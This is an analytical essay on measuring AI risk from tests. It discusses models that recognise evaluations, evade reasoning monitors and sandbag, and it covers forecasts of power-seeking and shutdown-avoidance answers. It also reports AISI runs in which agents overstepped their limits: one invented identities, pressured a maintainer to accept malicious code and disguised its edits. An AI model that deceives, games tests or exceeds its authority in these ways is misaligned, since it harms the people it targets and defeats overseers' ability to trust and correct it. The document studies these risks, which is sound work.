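These calculations assume that a harmful model behaves as badly in a test as it would elsewhere. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which reworks Carlsmith's argument, includes the precondition that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Summerfield and colleagues describe evidence that models can already tell to some extent. In one study, models read transcripts of conversations and were asked whether each was an evaluation. They were good at distinguishing evaluations from conversations with real users.

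Suppose a harmful model recognises a test half the time and behaves perfectly whenever it does. It then passes 55% of the time instead of 10%. If 20% of the models that training produces are harmful, 13% of those that pass are harmful, compared with 2.6% when harmful models never recognise the test. If they always recognise it, the figure is 21%, slightly higher than the 20% before the test, because the test removed a few harmless models and no harmful ones. Running 100 more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, since the harmful models would recognise those too.

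Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. If the model thinks a simulated attack is a game, it may do things it would refuse to do to real people. A failed test is still a reason for concern, but it doesn't show how often the model would fail if it knew the stakes were real.

One way to find out what a model believes about its situation is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI reports that this is less reliable for GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. OpenAI notes that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade the monitors, so it is much stronger evidence of what Astra can do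 than of what it tends to do.

### AISI's 122 runs

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally measured how often agents overstep in one kind of test. Its staff were comparing two simulated computer networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), they ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. On 28 July they noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and they stopped everything within about an hour. In ten of the runs, agents had taken a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations on the live internet.

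In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the runs. Scientific American reports that AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to.

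Both of the actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, and Mythos 5 was responsible for the other 17. This gives the following breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

Ten failures in 122 runs is a rate of about 8%. If the runs were independent and each had the same chance of going wrong, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4.5% to 14%, which is roughly the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. But the models clearly differed, so the 8% is an average that depends on how many runs each model had. For Mythos 5 alone, the rate was 21%.

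The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The interval therefore understates the true uncertainty. The choice of runs is also a problem, since people are calculating a rate for this batch because something went wrong in it. AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, and until it reports on those, nobody can say how typical the batch was.

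### Why the 8% does not apply to ordinary use

AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to find out the most the models could do. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the rules. That mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior, because in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

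If the 8% applied to ordinary use, a million uses would lead to about 80,000 incidents like these. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and that it doesn't yet know how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

Whether GPT-6 Astra appears to misbehave more or less than GPT-5.6 Sol depends on the tasks used to test them. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol. AISI tested the same two models in simulated hacking scenarios. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned attack through somebody else's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. AISI ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it noted that the models might have behaved differently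 because they recognised the simulation.

Astra therefore did better than Sol on one set of tasks and much worse on another, and both results can be right. Suppose that Sol does something seriously wrong in one of every 10,000 ordinary tasks, that Astra does so half as often, and that AISI's rates apply to hard hacking tasks. Astra then misbehaves less often overall only if hard hacking tasks make up less than about one in 4,600 of all uses. A company choosing between the models would need to know what its customers use them for.

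### What a clean record leaves open

A system that passes 3,000 tests in a row may still fail about once in 1,000 uses. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 3,000 clean results in a row is (1 − p)^3000, which is 5% when p is about 0.1% and higher when p is lower. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, n independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

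At a rate of 0.1%, a million uses would bring 1,000 failures. The true rate may well be zero, but the tests can't exclude 0.1%. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean trials. By the same rule, the 44 clean runs of the five other models in AISI's test are consistent with failure rates of up to about 7%. That is more than double the share that AISI observed for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the clean runs don't show that those models are safer than Sol.

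The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and somebody would notice a failure. Running 100 prompts 30 times each makes 3,000 trials but covers only 100 situations.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

Users send deployed language models billions of queries a day, more than any developer can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by estimating the *probability* that each query makes the model misbehave, whereas testers normally record only whether it did. This probability can be tiny but still above zero. For a specific harmful answer, they can calculate it directly, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. For less specific behaviour, they have to sample many answers to the same query.

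They then look at how the worst query's chance of producing the bad answer rises with the number of queries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this chance is one in 100 million for the worst of 100 queries and one in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000. Multiplying the number of queries by ten has halved the number of zeros in the odds, from eight to four. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will produce the bad answer once in 100 tries, and the worst of 100,000 once in ten. A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

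The mathematical reason to expect such a pattern comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave. With S for the share of queries that are more dangerous than a given one, and p for that query's probability of producing the behaviour, the relation is

log S = aψ + b, where ψ = −log(−log p)

Jones and colleagues fit the constants a and b to the ten most dangerous queries in the test and extend the line. They forecast the risk for 90,000 queries from 900, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the single worst query, their forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the whole sample. The simpler method is worse for safety because low forecasts falsely reassure people.

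The researchers also tried to forecast misaligned actions. They generated 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that make a language model act as, for example, a medical or sales assistant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given these prompts and answered multiple-choice questions about whether to gain power, avoid going offline or move its own parameters elsewhere. The researchers took small samples of prompts, none of which had made the model favour the misaligned answer, and used them to forecast how often prompts in the full set would do so. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

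A factor of 11 could still determine whether a company should release a product, but a forecast that close is much better than knowing only that the rate is below 3/n. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does with real tools. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source. The method works for failures that become gradually more likely as queries get stranger. A schemer that waits until it is sure that nobody is testing it might show no such gradual increase, and the line fitted to its test results would then give a forecast that is too low.

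### From present models to more capable ones

Even a perfect measurement covers only the tested model, while the worry is usually about its successors. For example, AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

In AISI's simulated hacking tests, GPT-5.5 completed no unsanctioned attacks, though it faced fewer tests than the later models. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were 6.3% and 29.2%. This trend is hard to extrapolate because a completed attack requires both an attempt and the skill to succeed. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 30% of runs, but one succeeds in a fifth of its attempts and the other in nine tenths. They would complete attacks in 6% and 27% of runs, close to the difference between Sol and Astra, even though they are equally inclined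 to attack. A model that often tries but lacks the skill to succeed would score zero, as would one that never tries. Developers should therefore count attempts as well as successes, because a model's failed attempts may be the best warning that its successor will complete attacks.

Thorstad expects inclinations to improve. He argues that as systems become more capable and meet a wider range of situations in training, they misapply their goals less often, much as people do. Serious flags on OpenAI's coding tasks fell by half, which fits his argument. GPT-6.1 Astra, which was shelved, doesn't fit it, because it was more capable but worse at staying within its limits. There are too few models, and too many changes between them, to establish either trend.

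### Many copies of one model

All the copies of a released model have the same parameters, so their failures may happen together. Suppose a model is used a million times, and each use has a one in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, there will almost certainly be around 1,000 of them. But suppose instead that every use fails if a common trigger appears, such as a message that spreads between agents, and none fail otherwise. If the trigger has a one in 1,000 chance of ever appearing, there will most likely be no failures, but there is a small chance of a million.

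The average number of failures is 1,000 in both cases, but people can deal with scattered failures one at a time and learn from them, while a million simultaneous failures could be a catastrophe even if each is minor. Testing also works much worse in the second case, because 3,000 clean trials provide no evidence about a trigger that never appeared in them. After AISI's runs and the attack on Hugging Face, treating failures as independent looks like a poor assumption for agents that can communicate.

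Different projects' outcomes are also correlated, because companies train on similar text and copy one another's methods. If 20 projects each have a 1% chance of disaster and their outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18%. If their outcomes are perfectly correlated, that chance is only 1%, but any disaster would happen in all 20 projects.

### Weighing an argument against a count

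Someone may expect trouble for theoretical reasons and then see a long run of tests with no failures. How much the tests should change their mind depends on whether the theory predicted failures that the tests could have revealed.

Suppose an argument leads someone to expect an agent to fail in one run out of 20, and they hold this belief about as firmly as if they had watched 20 runs and seen one failure. If they then observe 3,000 runs without a failure, a standard Bayesian calculation adds these to the imagined 20 and estimates the failure rate at one in 3,020, or about 0.03%. The original argument now hardly matters. If they had observed only ten runs without a failure, the estimate would be one in 30, or about 3%, and they should still give the argument most of the weight.

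Now suppose they think there is a 5% chance that the model is a schemer that would behave perfectly in any test. No number of clean tests will change that 5%, because an honest model would pass them too. It is reasonable to worry about a danger that tests can't detect, but the estimate needs a basis other than clean tests. A count of possible goals is a weak basis, and a better one would be evidence about what training rewards.

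Real schemers would probably make mistakes, though, especially if they were early, less capable models. If developers have a 30% chance of catching a schemer in each generation of models, and either every generation schemes or none does, then three generations without a catch lower the probability of scheming from 5% to about 1.8%. People who expect scheming should say in advance what these mistakes would look like, so that not seeing any can count against the theory.

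### One number or a range

Carlsmith gives point estimates because he thinks that phrases like "significant risk" are less informative and make it harder to disagree productively. He also asks readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. An alternative is to give an imprecise probability, a range of values that someone considers compatible with the evidence, without picking one as best.

A range can show whether the uncertainty matters for a decision. Suppose that delaying a release causes a loss of 1 unit and would prevent a disaster that causes a loss of 50. Delay is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 2%. An estimate of 5% favours delay, but a range of 1% to 10% includes values on both sides of that threshold, so reporting only the 5% hides how easily the recommendation could change. If the disaster would cause a loss of 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%. Every value in the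 range then favours delay, so there is no need to argue about which is right.

Ranges have drawbacks too. Their endpoints are as much a matter of judgement as a single estimate, and a company could use a very wide range as an excuse for doing whatever it likes. Multiplying all the lowest values and then all the highest, as in the sensitivity test that gave Carlsmith 1% to 40%, also makes the range too wide, because every premise is unlikely to be at its extreme at once. He found that sampling values at random from each range gave a somewhat narrower result, but this ignores that several estimates may be wrong in the same direction. If alignment turns out to be harder than expected, several of the later steps become more likely. Where nobody can defend even a range, one can still use Betz's methods to reason about which outcomes are possible.

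A project doesn't need the same precision at every step. Its developers may be able to measure to within a factor of two how often an agent exceeds its authority in ordinary coding tasks, while the probability that training has given it a goal it conceals could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The product of the two is at least as uncertain as the second figure, so reporting it to two decimal places would be false precision.
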